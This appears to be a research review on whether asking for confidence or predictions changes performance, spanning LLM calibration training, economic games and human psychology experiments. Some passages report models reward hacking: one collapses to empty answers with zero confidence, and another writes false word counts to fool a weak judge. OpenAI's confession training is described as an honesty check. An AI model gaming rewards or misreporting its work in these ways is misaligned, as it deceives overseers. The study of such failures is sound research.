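A joint reward that never favours a wrong answer can still affect how a model learns. In Tan and colleagues' test, Qwen3-4B abstained on 25% of the hard questions and got 18.9% right after training with the Brier penalty at a weight of 1. After training on correctness alone, it abstained on 6% and got 21.3% right. The untrained model had abstained on 27%, so the joint reward barely changed how often the model abstained, while the correctness reward removed most of its abstentions.

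Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue that the two goals conflict whenever a model is overconfident. Its more confident responses are usually more likely to be correct, so a training step that lowers average confidence by making those responses rarer will also lower accuracy. This does not contradict the proof by Damani and colleagues, which is about the response that gets the highest reward, because Ma and colleagues' result is about the direction of a single training step. Training can move in a poor direction before reaching a good solution, or stop before reaching one.

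Ma and colleagues found a larger loss of accuracy than the original experiments did. They trained Qwen3-8B and tested it on five sets of mathematics problems, some from difficult competitions. RLCR improved calibration, but its accuracy was 4.3% below that of their own method, which was as accurate as training on correctness alone.

Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, instead reward a model when its stated confidence matches how consistently it gives the same answer when asked repeatedly, whether or not that answer is right. Their full method also gives extra weight to responses for which the model correctly judges how closely its stated confidence matches that consistency. With this full method, average accuracy over ten datasets rose from 31% to 41% for Llama 3.1-8B and from 55% to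 57% for Qwen3-8B. Without the extra weighting, it rose to 40% and 59%. All these versions also received a reward for correct answers, so the results show that accuracy need not fall when models are trained on confidence, but not that this training made them more accurate.

### Keeping the two rewards apart

The economists' remedy of paying for one task at random would not work for the joint reward. It counters risk aversion, but reinforcement learning already optimizes for the highest average reward. Drawing one of the two rewards at random would halve the average for every response, leaving their ranking unchanged. With the double Brier penalty, the honest attempt at p = 0.4 would average −0.04 instead of −0.08, which is still below the 0 for the deliberately wrong answer.

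A player in an economic game usually predicts what someone else will do, but the model predicts whether its own answer is right, and it can make a prediction that it is wrong come true by answering badly. Making the confidence reward small enough removes the incentive to do this, as with the Brier penalty at a weight of 1. The alternative is to train the answer without the confidence reward.

Ma and colleagues do this by giving the reasoning and the confidence score separate rewards. During each update, the reward for one part has no direct effect on the tokens of the other. *UCPO* describes a related method that compares certain and uncertain responses with separate group averages. This is meant to remove a bias that, according to the paper, causes reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what the trainer wanted.

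The separation can matter a great deal. Damani and colleagues took a model that had already learned to answer HotpotQA questions and trained it further on the Brier penalty alone. When the penalty applied to the whole response, the model began to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, and its accuracy fell from 63% to zero. When the penalty applied only to the confidence score and the analysis before it, accuracy stayed at 62%. An economist could separate the two in a similar way by paying one person to make the choice and another to predict the result.

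OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) applies the same idea to a broader kind of self-report. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a "confession" after its main answer. A new message prompts the model to list the instructions it should have followed, assess whether it followed them, and note any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty, and this score never changes the reward for the main answer. In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average.

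In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) compare this to an anonymous tip line that rewards people for reporting their own misconduct and lets them keep what they gained from it. They expect honest confessions to earn more reward because the truth is usually easier to support with evidence than a lie. If a false confession would fool the judge half the time, an honest one earns more on average as long as the judge accepts it more than half the time.

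The separation protected the confession but did not improve the main answer. In one experiment, OpenAI used a weak judge to score both. The tasks included writing sentences with exact word counts, and the model learned to put false counts such as "(12)" after its sentences, which the judge often accepted. The weak judge's scores for the answers rose while a stronger evaluator's scores fell. Over the same period the confessions became more accurate, and by the end the model admitted nearly every failure. The false counts still earned a reward, so training kept reinforcing them. Telling whether confession training itself changes the main answer requires a comparison with a model trained without confessions. OpenAI trained one, but its announcement gives no scores for it.

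Separate rewards remove the incentive to hedge, but they do not guarantee that the main answer stays the same. *Split Personality Training* (2026) notes that confession training changes the same weights the model uses for ordinary tasks, so it could in theory make the model worse at them. The paper proposes putting the honest reporting into a small set of additional weights and switching them off while the model writes its main answer.

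The reward for an answer can also affect what a model reports about it. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, trained a small model 20 times on arithmetic puzzles with a reward for correct solutions and none for admitting failure. Across runs, 34% to 49% of its solutions were correct, but it admitted between 26% and 90% of its failures. An admission of failure follows a wrong answer, so the answer's low score also discourages the admission. When the researchers prevented that score from affecting the admission in three pairs of runs, the admission rate rose by an average of 19 percentage points. Larger follow-up experiments did not show that this change reliably made the runs more alike.

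## Predicting another player's move before choosing one's own

Predicting an opponent's move can change a player's own move even when the prediction earns no money and so gives her nothing to hedge. To predict his move, she has to think about him, when she might otherwise have looked only at her own payoffs. She may then work out her best move against each of his possible moves. In a game where players can help each other, the question may also remind her of what people normally do, or ought to do.

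These effects are possible only if the player wasn't already acting on a clear belief. Rutström and Wilcox (2008), in *Stated Beliefs Versus Inferred Beliefs*, suggest that many players act without one. The thinking behind a move may be largely unconscious, so a player may lean towards one option with little idea of what she expects the other player to do. When an experimenter asks her for a probability, she has to estimate her own belief, partly from that leaning. The estimate may be wrong, and the effort of making it may change how she plays.

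### Predictions in a public goods game

Suppose four players receive 20 tokens each. Each player keeps some and contributes the rest to a common project, which pays 0.4 tokens to every player for each token contributed. A player who contributes c₁ while the others contribute c₂, c₃ and c₄ earns

20 − c₁ + 0.4(c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + c₄).

If everyone contributes everything, each player earns 32. If nobody contributes, each earns 20. If one player keeps all her tokens while the other three contribute all of theirs, she earns 44 and they each earn 24. In the repeated game, the players play a fixed number of rounds.

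A contributed token costs the player 1 and returns 0.4, so she loses 0.6 whatever the others do. If she cares only about her own money in that round, her prediction is irrelevant and she should contribute nothing. Asking for a prediction may lower contributions by helping her notice this, because she has to imagine what the others will contribute and may see that giving loses money in every case. But many people are conditional cooperators, who want to give if others give. For them the prediction matters, and thinking about a generous group could make them more generous.

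Experiments have found that asking people to predict other players' moves can change their own in either direction or not at all. Croson (2000), in *Thinking like a game theorist*, found that people contributed less when she asked how much they thought others would contribute. Wilcox and Feltovich (2000), in *Thinking Like a Game Theorist*, a short comment on her paper, report a similar experiment in which asking did not lower contributions. They found no completely satisfying explanation in the small differences between the two experiments. Gächter and Renner (2010), in *The effects of (incentivized) belief elicitation in public goods experiments*, compared repeated games with paid predictions, unpaid predictions and no predictions. Contributions tended to be higher with paid predictions than with unpaid predictions or none.

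Hedging probably doesn't explain that increase. A player can't insure herself against a wrong prediction by giving more, because each token she gives costs her 0.6 however much the others give. Payment may have worked by making people think harder about the others. Gächter and Renner found that when predictions were paid, they were more accurate, and people's own contributions rose slightly more steeply with the contributions they expected from others.

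The conflicting results could also reflect different mixes of people. If the question leads selfish players to give less and conditional cooperators to give more, the average can rise, fall, or stay the same while most players change how much they give. The conflict could also be due to chance. Players in a repeated game react to each other, so 48 people in fixed groups of four provide only 12 independent observations, and a few groups where cooperation collapses early can shift the average for a whole condition.

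Croson also used a prisoner's dilemma, in which two players earned 75 each if both cooperated and 30 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 85 and the other player 25. As in the public goods game, the selfish choice pays more whatever the other player does. Rutström and Wilcox report that asking for a guess strongly affected play here too. Croson paid nothing for correct guesses, so hedging cannot have caused this effect.

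### A game with one tempting payoff

Rutström and Wilcox wanted to know whether the same thing happens in a game where the best move does depend on the opponent. They used an uneven version of matching pennies, with these payoffs:

| | Column player chooses left | Column player chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row player chooses up** | Row 19, column 0 | Row 0, column 1 |
| **Row player chooses down** | Row 0, column 1 | Row 1, column 0 |

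Each point was worth 20 cents, so the row player could win $3.80 in a round and the column player only 20 cents. Students in South Carolina played 36 rounds with the same partner. In 40 pairs, nobody made predictions. In another 46, each player guessed the partner's choice before every round, with no payment for correct guesses. In the last 46, each player stated a probability in steps of ten percentage points and earned up to 10 cents for it under a quadratic scoring rule, which was too little to hedge against missing the $3.80.

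Row players who gave scored probabilities chose "up" at a different rate from those who made no predictions, but only in the first 12 rounds (p = 0.04 on one test and 0.055 on another). Over all 36 rounds, the two groups chose "up" at about the same rate. Row players who made unpaid guesses were indistinguishable from those who made none, and column players did not differ between conditions. Rutström and Wilcox compared several blocks of rounds and pairs of conditions, so p-values this close to 0.05 are weak evidence by themselves.

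They then fitted a statistical model of how players learn about their partners, which showed a much clearer difference between scored probabilities and no predictions (p = 0.001). They used the model to infer from people's moves what they seemed to believe at the start. Row players who made no predictions started out as if their partner had an 89% chance of choosing left, compared with 62% for those who made unpaid guesses and 45% for those who gave scored probabilities. The shares of column players who actually chose left in the first round were 40%, 22% and 35%, respectively. The 89% is a rough estimate, with a standard error of 29 points, but the gap between it and the 45% is statistically significant. Row players who made no predictions needed about twenty rounds before their apparent beliefs were as accurate as those of players who gave scored probabilities.

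Playing up was still the better choice under the more realistic belief. In a single round, up has the higher average payoff whenever 19q > 1 − q, where q is the chance that the other player chooses left, so any chance above 5% is enough. But people don't always pick the better option, and they pick it less reliably when its advantage is smaller. Up is worth about 17 points more than down if the row player believes the chance of left is 89%, but only 8 points more if she believes it is 45%. She also has reason not to choose up too often, because her partner will learn to choose right.

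Rutström and Wilcox suggest that the 19-point payoff attracts row players almost automatically, and that stating a probability makes them consider why a column player would choose left against someone who wants to choose up. Column players can win only 1 point with either option, so they have no such impulse to correct. The published version, *Stated Beliefs versus Inferred Beliefs* (2009), describes the question as a possible substitute for experience, since its effect appears early and then fades.

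It is less clear why the scored probabilities changed play more than the unpaid guesses did. The two tasks differed in form as well as payment. One group picked a row from a table of eleven probabilities, each with two possible payments, while the other only named an option. Thinking in probabilities may have been enough to change play, even without payment. Croson's result shows that an unpaid guess can have an effect, at least in another game.

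### Why other experiments found nothing

Rutström and Wilcox list three papers that found no significant effect of asking for beliefs. One is the comment by Wilcox and Feltovich. In another, by Nyarko and Schotter (2002), people played a simple game repeatedly and stated their beliefs in each round. The third, *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games* by Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker (2008), used 14 different two-player games.

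In Nyarko and Schotter's game, the row player earned 3, 5 or 6 points and the column player 2, 3 or 5, so neither had a payoff as tempting as the 19. If asking for a prediction matters only when it counters an impulse, it should have had little effect here. This explanation is plausible, but Rutström and Wilcox proposed it after seeing the results, and it relies on comparing three games that also differ in other ways.

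A simpler possibility is that some experiments could not have detected an effect. Before running their own, Rutström and Wilcox simulated players who learn by forming beliefs about their partner and players who repeat whatever has paid off. They checked how often a standard test would distinguish 40 pairs of one kind from 40 pairs of the other. With a top payoff of 19, the test detected the difference in row players' late-round choices 85% of the time. With a top payoff of 2, it did so 11% of the time, and in ordinary matching pennies 5% of the time, which is its false-alarm rate. In games without a lopsided payoff, people could therefore switch to a completely different way of choosing with almost no change in how often they make each move.

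This cannot explain why the column players in the uneven game showed no effect. In the simulations, the test almost always detected a difference in their early choices, which supports the idea that only the tempted players were affected. However, the simulated difference was large, so the test could still have missed a modest change in the column players.

### Whether people act on the beliefs they state

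Asking people to predict another player's move can change their own move through their beliefs only if they use those beliefs when they choose. Economists test this by checking whether people choose the best response, which is the move that would pay most on average if their stated belief were correct. In experiments by Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker, people failed to choose the best response to their stated beliefs in almost half of the games. That is only moderately better than picking at random among the three options in each game, which would fail about two thirds of the time.

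Random mistakes did not explain all of this inconsistency. People seemed to pay more attention to their opponent's incentives when they stated beliefs than when they chose moves. This is another reason a belief question might not change a player's move, since she can think carefully about her opponent when answering it and then go back to her own payoffs when choosing.

Wolff and Folli (2024) found that making people less sure of their beliefs led them to more often choose moves that contradicted those beliefs. They explain this with a model in which a person draws a new sample of possibilities each time she needs a belief. If she is unsure, the sample she uses to state her prediction of the other player's move may differ from the one she uses to choose her own.

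Even a perfect match between a player's reported belief and move can be misleading, because the player may have based the belief on the move. Bauer and Wolff (2018) found that when people thought about what their particular opponent was doing, they fitted the reported belief to the action they had taken. When they thought about people in general, they tended to assume that others were like themselves. Bauer and Wolff conclude that there may be no "innocent" way to ask people what they believe.

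Asking can also make play more consistent with beliefs. In the uneven matching pennies game, the model of belief-based learning described row players' choices much better when they gave scored probabilities than when they made no predictions. Researchers who collect beliefs to test whether people act on them may therefore find more belief-based play than would occur without the question. However, row players' choices correlated less with the probabilities they stated (0.21) than with beliefs that the researchers inferred from the partner's past moves (0.29). Nyarko and Schotter had found that stated beliefs predicted choices better than inferred ones.

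Schotter and Trevino (2014) reviewed the laboratory evidence and are more optimistic. They conclude that people generally act on the beliefs they report, and that collecting those beliefs seems "not too intrusive". This describes the average experiment reasonably well, but Croson's games and the early rounds of the uneven game are exceptions.

### Language models that predict before they choose

In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) ran a close machine equivalent of these experiments. GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 played two-player games for ten rounds, against each other and against simple programmed strategies. Each prompt described the payoffs, listed the earlier moves and asked for a one-token answer, "F" or "J".

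GPT-4 did well in games that reward self-interest and badly in some that require coordination. One of the latter is the Battle of the Sexes, in which two players earn points only if they choose the same option, but each prefers a different one. People who play it repeatedly often take turns. When GPT-4 faced a program that alternated between the two options, it kept choosing its own favourite. The program started with GPT-4's favourite, so always choosing that option matches the program in five rounds out of ten. Changing the order of the options, their labels or the units of the payoffs made no difference.

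GPT-4 could still predict its partner's moves. When the researchers asked it for the partner's next move, it predicted the alternating pattern correctly from round 5. When they described the game as one between two other players, it did so from round 3. They then asked GPT-4 to predict the partner's move before choosing its own, and it began to alternate in round 6. If it stayed in step with its partner until the end, it matched in all of the last five rounds, compared with two for a player that always chose its preferred option.

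This is a clear change, but it comes from a single short game. Repeating the game would have given little new information, because the researchers set the model's temperature to zero, which makes it choose the most likely token each time. They also describe the intervention both as asking for a prediction and as asking the model "to imagine the possible actions and their outcomes", the second of which is a request to reason about the whole decision. The intervention also had GPT-4 write something before its move, which the original prompt's one-token limit had prevented. Akata and colleagues compare the method to chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers and often does better as a result.

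In the prisoner's dilemma, researchers told GPT-4 what to expect from the other player instead of asking it to predict. Without this information, GPT-4 never cooperated again with a partner that defected once and then always cooperated. When told in advance that the partner would do this, it defected in every round, which earned it the most points. When told only that the other player sometimes made mistakes, it began cooperating again in round 3. Knowing the partner's exact moves gave GPT-4 no selfish reason to cooperate, but the remark about mistakes gave it a reason to forgive the defection. In a game like this, what a prompt implies about how to treat the other player can affect the model's choices more than the prediction does.

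### The prediction or the extra text

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, tried the method on several open-weight models and came closer to testing its parts separately. The models played 100 rounds against very simple partners, such as one that always chose "rock" in rock, paper, scissors. The researchers measured how many points per round a model lost compared with the best possible play. Random play in rock, paper, scissors loses 1 point per round.

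A Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters predicted its partner's move correctly 97% of the time but lost 0.97 points per round. Even when it correctly predicted "rock", it played almost as if it were choosing at random. It would have lost only 0.05 points per round if it had acted on its predictions.

The researchers then varied what a later model, Llama 3 70B, wrote or read before it moved. The table gives the points it lost per round, so lower is better. The scales differ between games.

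| Before choosing a move, the model… | Rock, paper, scissors | Battle of the Sexes | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| answered directly | 0.44 | 1.39 | 1.00 |
| wrote out its reasoning | 0.21 | 2.48 | 0.89 |
| predicted the partner's move in answer to a question | 0.26 | 1.61 | 0.55 |
| received a prediction taken from its own token probabilities | 0.38 | 3.44 | 0.80 |
| learned the partner's actual move | 0.24 | 1.34 | 0.84 |

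In rock, paper, scissors, predicting first reduced the loss by about 40%, but general reasoning worked at least as well. In the Battle of the Sexes, where Akata and colleagues had seen GPT-4 improve, predicting first did not help Llama 3. Even telling it the partner's actual move made almost no difference. A player who knows the partner's move only has to match it, so Llama 3 mainly struggled to turn a belief into a move. Mixtral, another open-weight model, had the same difficulty. With one version of the method, 97% of its predictions in the Battle of the Sexes were correct, but it lost 2.08 points per round, compared with the 0.18 it would have lost by following them.

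The most surprising result is in the prisoner's dilemma. Against a partner that always makes the same move, defecting earns more whatever that move is, so a points-maximizing player doesn't need a prediction. Yet predicting first cut Llama 3's losses by almost half, clearly more than telling it the partner's actual move did. The benefit must have come from something other than the information in the prediction. The question may have led the model to compare the payoffs, much as Croson's question may have led people to notice that the selfish choice always earns more. The benefit may also have been a side effect of the wording, since Llama 3's play in this game was very sensitive to the prompt. When Riemer and colleagues told it the partner's actual move and reminded it to maximize its reward, it lost 0.77 points per round. When they also deleted the payoff table, it lost 0.24.

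Models can also play better than their predictions would suggest. A version of DeepSeek-R1 with 32 billion parameters, trained to reason at length before answering, lost only 0.07 points per round in rock, paper, scissors against a partner that never changed its move. When asked, it predicted that partner's move correctly 64% of the time, and it would have lost 0.54 points per round if it had acted on those predictions. But in the prisoner's dilemma, against a partner that responded to its moves, it predicted 89% of the partner's moves correctly and lost 4.79 points per round. A model's stated prediction, accurate or not, is therefore a poor guide to the basis of its move.

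All of these models are old, and the much stronger models of 2026 may act on their predictions more reliably. They may also predict a partner's move without being asked if they reason before every move, so asking would add little. For the models in these two papers, the evidence suggests that the belief alone does not explain the changes in play. A correct belief was often not enough to improve play, and a prediction sometimes helped where it should have been irrelevant. The extra reasoning text is a more likely cause in several cases, but it does not explain everything, because free reasoning made Llama 3 considerably worse in the Battle of the Sexes.

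A more direct test would change only the prediction. Suppose a model playing the Battle of the Sexes writes "The other player will choose F" and then chooses F. The researcher can replace "F" with "J" in the prediction and let the model choose again. If the model now chooses J, it is using the content of the prediction. If it still chooses F, the written prediction did not determine the move, and any improvement over a direct answer probably came from the extra text or from the question itself.

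To separate those two, the researcher would need another version in which the model writes a sentence of similar length that isn't about the partner, such as a restatement of the rules. If play improves just as much, predicting the partner's move helps no more than writing the other sentence. The prisoner's dilemma is a further check, because swapping the prediction there should not affect a model that is trying to earn the most points. If the model cooperates whenever the prediction is that the partner will cooperate, it is either returning an expected favour or repeating a word. The researcher can also ask for the prediction in a separate conversation, where it cannot influence the move, to find out whether the model acts on its beliefs without being asked about them.

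## Confidence ratings and human performance on tests

Asking people how confident they are in their own answers is the closest human parallel to asking a language model how sure it is. The belief questions in economic games are a looser parallel because they are about what another person will do. Psychologists disagree about whether rating confidence helps or harms performance, partly because it doesn't seem to affect everyone in the same way.

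### Opposite results on the same reasoning test

Much of this work uses Raven's Progressive Matrices, a reasoning test made of visual patterns. Double and Birney report that in their 2017 experiment, students who rated their confidence solved more problems than those who did not, in about the same time. In *Do confidence ratings prime confidence?* (2019), they put effects of this kind at around d = 0.4, a difference of 0.4 standard deviations between group averages. On the 12-item version they used in that paper, this would be about one extra correct answer.

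In contrast, Birney and colleagues (2017) found that business managers did worse when they rated their confidence. According to Double and Birney, this result comes from comparing two separate studies, one with ratings and one without, so the managers may have differed in other ways. The effect of ratings also seemed to depend on difficulty, since managers who gave them did better on the easy items and worse on the difficult ones.

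Double and Birney's second 2017 experiment suggested a reason for the disagreement. Before the test, they measured older adults' reasoning ability and their confidence in it. Confidence ratings improved the scores of people who were confident in their reasoning and lowered the scores of people who were not, even after the researchers took ability into account. The two effects cancelled out, so the groups with and without ratings had similar average scores.

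For self-confidence to explain the conflicting results for students and managers, the managers would have to be less confident than the students, which would be surprising. But self-confidence does suggest how a rating might affect performance. Being asked "How confident are you?" may remind people of what they already believe about their ability. Someone who thinks she is good at puzzles may then persist with a hard item, while someone who doubts her ability may worry or give up.

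### Whether the word "confident" matters

If ratings work by reminding people of such beliefs, they may work even when they aren't about the test. Double and Birney tested this online with 102 people, who predicted their scores before they started. After each Raven's item, one group rated their confidence in their answer, another rated their confidence that two coloured squares were exactly the same colour, and a third rated "to what extent" the squares were the same colour.

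The three groups' average scores were almost identical, at 7.06, 7.18 and 6.88 out of 12, but a high predicted score was associated with better performance only in the two groups that saw the word "confident". The difference was about as large when the word referred to the squares as when it referred to the answer, which suggests that it was not caused by people reflecting on their answers.

A second experiment, with 121 people, compared "How confident are you that you answered the previous item correctly?" with "How likely is it…?" and with the neutral question about squares. Average scores were 5.98, 6.52 and 6.33 respectively. This time, people who had predicted low scores did worse with the "confident" question than with the one about squares. The "likely" question made no significant difference, whatever score people had predicted.

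Double and Birney recommend avoiding the word "confident", but their evidence is weaker than it looks. When they compared "confident" with "likely" directly, neither the averages nor the link with predicted scores differed significantly (p = 0.16 and 0.24). The p-values for the main findings were between 0.029 and 0.048, and the people who reacted were the confident ones in the first experiment but the unconfident ones in the second. They also excluded anyone with two or fewer correct answers, which was 18% of participants in the first experiment and 25% in the second. This removes people who clicked through without trying, but it may also remove people whom the ratings discouraged.

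The wording also affected how well the ratings separated correct answers from wrong ones. Double and Birney measured this with a correlation, where 1 means perfect separation and 0 means the ratings are uninformative. The correlation was 0.68 for "confident" and 0.44 for "likely". A researcher who switches to neutral wording to protect performance may therefore get a less useful measure of confidence.

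### Changed goals

Ratings could also change what people are trying to do. In *The Interplay Between Self-evaluation, Goal Orientation, and Self-efficacy on Performance and Learning* (2017), Double and Birney gave 85 adults (average age 64) a test in which they combined coloured shapes according to rules. The rules stayed on the screen, so nobody had to memorize them. They then gave the participants a surprise test of how many rules they remembered.

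Among people who had predicted high scores, those who rated their confidence solved more problems but remembered fewer rules. Ratings made no difference to people who had predicted low scores. Double and Birney conclude that ratings shifted confident people's focus from learning the material to getting each item right. This reading is plausible, but they inferred it from the scores, the experiment was fairly small, and 11 people skipped the memory test.

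Double and Birney also describe a timed reasoning test in which confidence ratings did not raise the total number of problems people solved. When they had to rate themselves, people who started out confident spent longer on each problem and got more of the problems they attempted right, while less confident people moved on faster and got fewer right. Rating every item also made people less accurate when they estimated their overall score at the end, because their estimates stayed closer to what they had predicted before the test.

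Memory researchers have found similar changes when they ask for judgements of learning, in which people study pairs of words and rate how likely they are to recall each pair later. A 2018 meta-analysis by Double, Birney and Walker found that these judgements slightly improved recall of related pairs, such as "doctor" and "nurse", and had no effect on unrelated ones. The results varied widely, with recall improving in some cases and getting worse in others. One explanation is that making the judgement leads people to think about how the words are connected, which helps them remember the pair. *Diminished reactivity effect of confidence rating on perceptual decision-making in depression* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 meta-analysis that found a modest benefit for free recall and a medium-to-large one for recognition.

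Memory judgements can also impair recall. When Mitchum and colleagues (2016) mixed related and unrelated pairs in one list, people who made judgements remembered fewer of the unrelated pairs than people who did not. This happened only when people controlled their own study time, which suggests that the judgements led them to concentrate on the easier pairs.

### Slower and more careful decisions

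Lei and colleagues (2020) showed people a rectangle divided into orange and blue areas and asked which colour filled more of it. People were slower and more accurate when they had to rate their confidence after each decision. Earlier experiments by Baranski and Petrusic had also found that rating confidence slowed decisions, but without a significant change in accuracy.

Li, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence ratings increase response thresholds in decision making*, tested two explanations for the slowing. A rating may act as a second task that takes attention away from the decision, or it may make people feel less certain and therefore more cautious. To tell these apart, the researchers used the drift-diffusion model, which treats a decision as a running total of noisy evidence. The total starts halfway between two boundaries, one for each answer, and drifts towards the correct one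 at an average rate v. The person answers when it reaches either boundary. If the boundaries are a distance a apart and the noise has a variance of 1 per second, the chance of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−av)),

and the average time to decide is

(a / 2v) × (2P − 1).

For example, with v = 1 and a = 1.4, a person is right 80% of the time and takes 0.42 seconds to decide. If a second task disrupts evidence gathering and lowers v to 0.8, accuracy falls to 75% and the decision slows to 0.44 seconds. If the person instead becomes more cautious and a rises to 1.66, the decision also slows, to 0.56 seconds, but accuracy rises to 84%.

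Li and colleagues ran two experiments with 28 people each, one with coloured areas and one in which people judged which of two circles contained more dots. Everyone did some blocks with confidence ratings and some without. In the blocks without ratings, people pressed a highlighted number key after each decision, so that they made a movement similar to giving a rating. Ratings made people slower and more accurate in both experiments. The estimated distance between the decision boundaries rose by 0.26 and 0.22, while the drift rate did not detectably change. This supports the explanation that ratings make people more cautious over the explanation that ratings compete with the decision for attention.

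In *Confidence judgments interfere with perceptual decision making*, Double and Birney (2024) found a different result when people had to decide and rate their confidence at the same time. They briefly showed students two squares, one with 45 dots and one with 55, and asked which had more. The options were "left" and "right" in some blocks, and "definitely left", "maybe left", "maybe right" and "definitely right" in others. A second experiment added blocks in which people chose a side first and then rated their confidence. The table shows these results beside those of Li and colleagues, who reported median response times, whereas Double and Birney reported means.

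| Task | When people rated | Accuracy without rating | Accuracy with rating | Response time without rating | Response time with rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured areas, 28 people | After deciding | 79% | 82% | 1.52 s | 1.74 s |
| Dots in circles, 28 people | After deciding | 85% | 87% | 0.94 s | 1.06 s |
| Dots in squares, 40 people | After deciding | 79.2% | 79.8% | 1.41 s | 1.41 s |
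| Dots in squares, same 40 people | While deciding | 79.2% | 71.3% | 1.41 s | 1.70 s |
| Dots in squares, another 40 people | While deciding | 78% | 75% | 1.17 s | 1.55 s |

Rating confidence while deciding clearly lowered accuracy in these experiments. Double and Birney suggest that it draws attention to information that doesn't help with the decision, such as people's general beliefs about their ability. A simpler explanation is that four options may be harder to choose between than two. To test this, the researchers made some people wait 4.5 seconds after the dots disappeared before they saw the options, and the loss of accuracy vanished. They take this as evidence against the simpler explanation, since there were still four options. But people who had already decided during the wait would not have been disturbed by the extra options. Blocks with four options unrelated to confidence would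 be a better test.

It is less clear why rating afterwards helped in Li and colleagues' experiments but not in Double and Birney's. One possible reason is that Li and colleagues left each picture on the screen until the person answered, so a cautious person could keep looking. Double and Birney showed the dots for only 0.16 seconds, so people had little to gain by waiting.

*The Effect of Confidence Rating on a Primary Visual Task* (Bonder and Gopher, 2019) offers some evidence against this explanation. Bonder and Gopher showed 44 students a square for 0.08 seconds and asked which side had a small gap. One group rated their confidence during 200 practice trials, another had a pause of the same average length, and a third practised normally. All three then did 400 trials without ratings. The group that had practised with ratings was more accurate than the group that had practised normally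 (p = 0.036), but its advantage over the group with pauses was not quite significant (p = 0.053), so some of the benefit may have come from the pause. If the rest came from the ratings, it continued after the ratings stopped, which would be a problem for any experiment that alternates between blocks with and without ratings.

Caution alone may not improve accuracy. Zhang and colleagues gave the coloured-area task to 94 young people with depression and 97 without. Ratings slowed both groups and raised their decision thresholds, but only the people without depression became more accurate. In the drift-diffusion analysis, ratings appeared to have different effects on how efficiently the two groups gathered evidence. Zhang and colleagues, like Double and Birney in 2024, describe the overall evidence on accuracy as inconsistent.

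### Which explanations could apply to a model

When people rate their confidence after answering a question, the rating can affect that answer only if they expected to give it or had already rated earlier answers. Neither applies to a model if the researcher starts a new conversation for each question and asks about confidence in a follow-up message. The explanations proposed for people can therefore apply to the model's initial answer only if the original prompt mentions the confidence rating or the researcher asks several questions in the same conversation.

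Priming is the explanation that applies most easily to language models, because it only requires a word to appear in the prompt. The effect may still differ from the one in people, which depended on what they already believed about their ability and grew as they saw the word after each item. A researcher could easily repeat the experiment with the coloured squares on a model by adding a sentence that uses "confident" about something irrelevant, then comparing the answers with those from a prompt that asks how likely the answer is to be correct.

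Competition for attention applies less directly to language models. People had to judge dots they could no longer see, while a model's question stays in its context. However, a researcher can make a model choose its answer and its confidence in one step by offering options such as "definitely left" and "maybe left". This could make the choice harder for a model too. Asking about confidence in a follow-up question would avoid this problem.

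A person who becomes more cautious takes longer, and a model that reasons before it answers could similarly write more before settling on an answer. A model that must answer in the next token can't do this. Researchers can test for this effect by counting reasoning tokens with and without the confidence request, then checking whether any gain in accuracy remains when they hold the length of the reasoning fixed. Research on people who think aloud suggests that the kind of reasoning matters too. Double and Birney cite a meta-analysis of 94 studies in which voicing one's thoughts did not change performance, but having to explain them improved it.

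Changes in goals depend much more on the human situation. A person taking a timed test must decide whether to persist or move on, and may want to learn something for later. She also gets tired, which Li and colleagues suggest may be why some earlier experiments with more trials found no gain in accuracy. A model that receives each question in a separate call has no later item to save time for, does not tire, and cannot carry what it learns from one call to the next. It may still treat a confidence request as a hint that accuracy matters, but that would be an effect of the instruction. A trade-off closer to the human one could arise when a model works through many problems in one long session with a limited budget.

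The best human parallel to a model writing its probability before its answer is a person rating whether a problem is solvable before trying to solve it. In *Do Prospective Confidence Ratings Enhance Problem-Solving?* (2023), Double and Birney found in two experiments that these ratings also changed performance, but that the effect did not depend on people's prior belief in their ability. Double's 2018 doctoral thesis, *Reactivity to Confidence Ratings During Reasoning and Problem Solving*, reports that ratings made in advance improved performance. Such ratings may lead people to plan their effort without making them dwell on their ability, so results for ratings made after an answer may be a poor guide to prompts that ask for confidence first.

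Effects that cancel out are also easier to find in models than in people. A person can't attempt the same puzzle twice as if it were new, so psychologists have to rely on traits such as self-confidence to work out who gained and who lost. Researchers can give a model the same question afresh, which lets them compare results on individual questions. Given the managers' results on Raven's matrices, it would make sense to look separately at the questions the model usually gets right and the ones it usually gets wrong.

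## Adding a confidence request to a model's prompt

The simplest way to find out whether a confidence request changes a model's answers is to ask the same questions with and without it. Zhang and colleagues did this while comparing stated confidence with token probabilities, because asking for stated confidence might have changed the probabilities. They tested 16 base models, which are trained only to continue text, and 14 instruction-tuned models, which are trained further to follow requests. All 30 are open-weight models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, and nearly all have between 3 and 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

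### Eight tasks with and without the request

The models answered up to 200 multiple-choice questions from each of eight tasks. These included judging whether a sentence was grammatical, picking the humorous misspelling of an artist's or film's name, and answering exam questions from many subjects. The prompt asked the models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 after answering, so the request could influence their choice of answer but the rating could not.

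Because the tasks offer different numbers of options, Zhang and colleagues adjusted accuracy for guessing. If a model gets a share A of the questions right and each question has K options, its normalized accuracy is

(A − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K),

which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect score. On four-option questions, a normalized accuracy of 0.367 means that 52.5% of the answers are correct. The table also gives the average probability that the models assigned to the option they chose. The base models received two versions of the request, one with long instructions and one that took up a single line.

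| Models and request | Normalized accuracy with request | Normalized accuracy without | Answer probability with request | Answer probability without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned | 0.367 | 0.370 | 0.875 | 0.881 |
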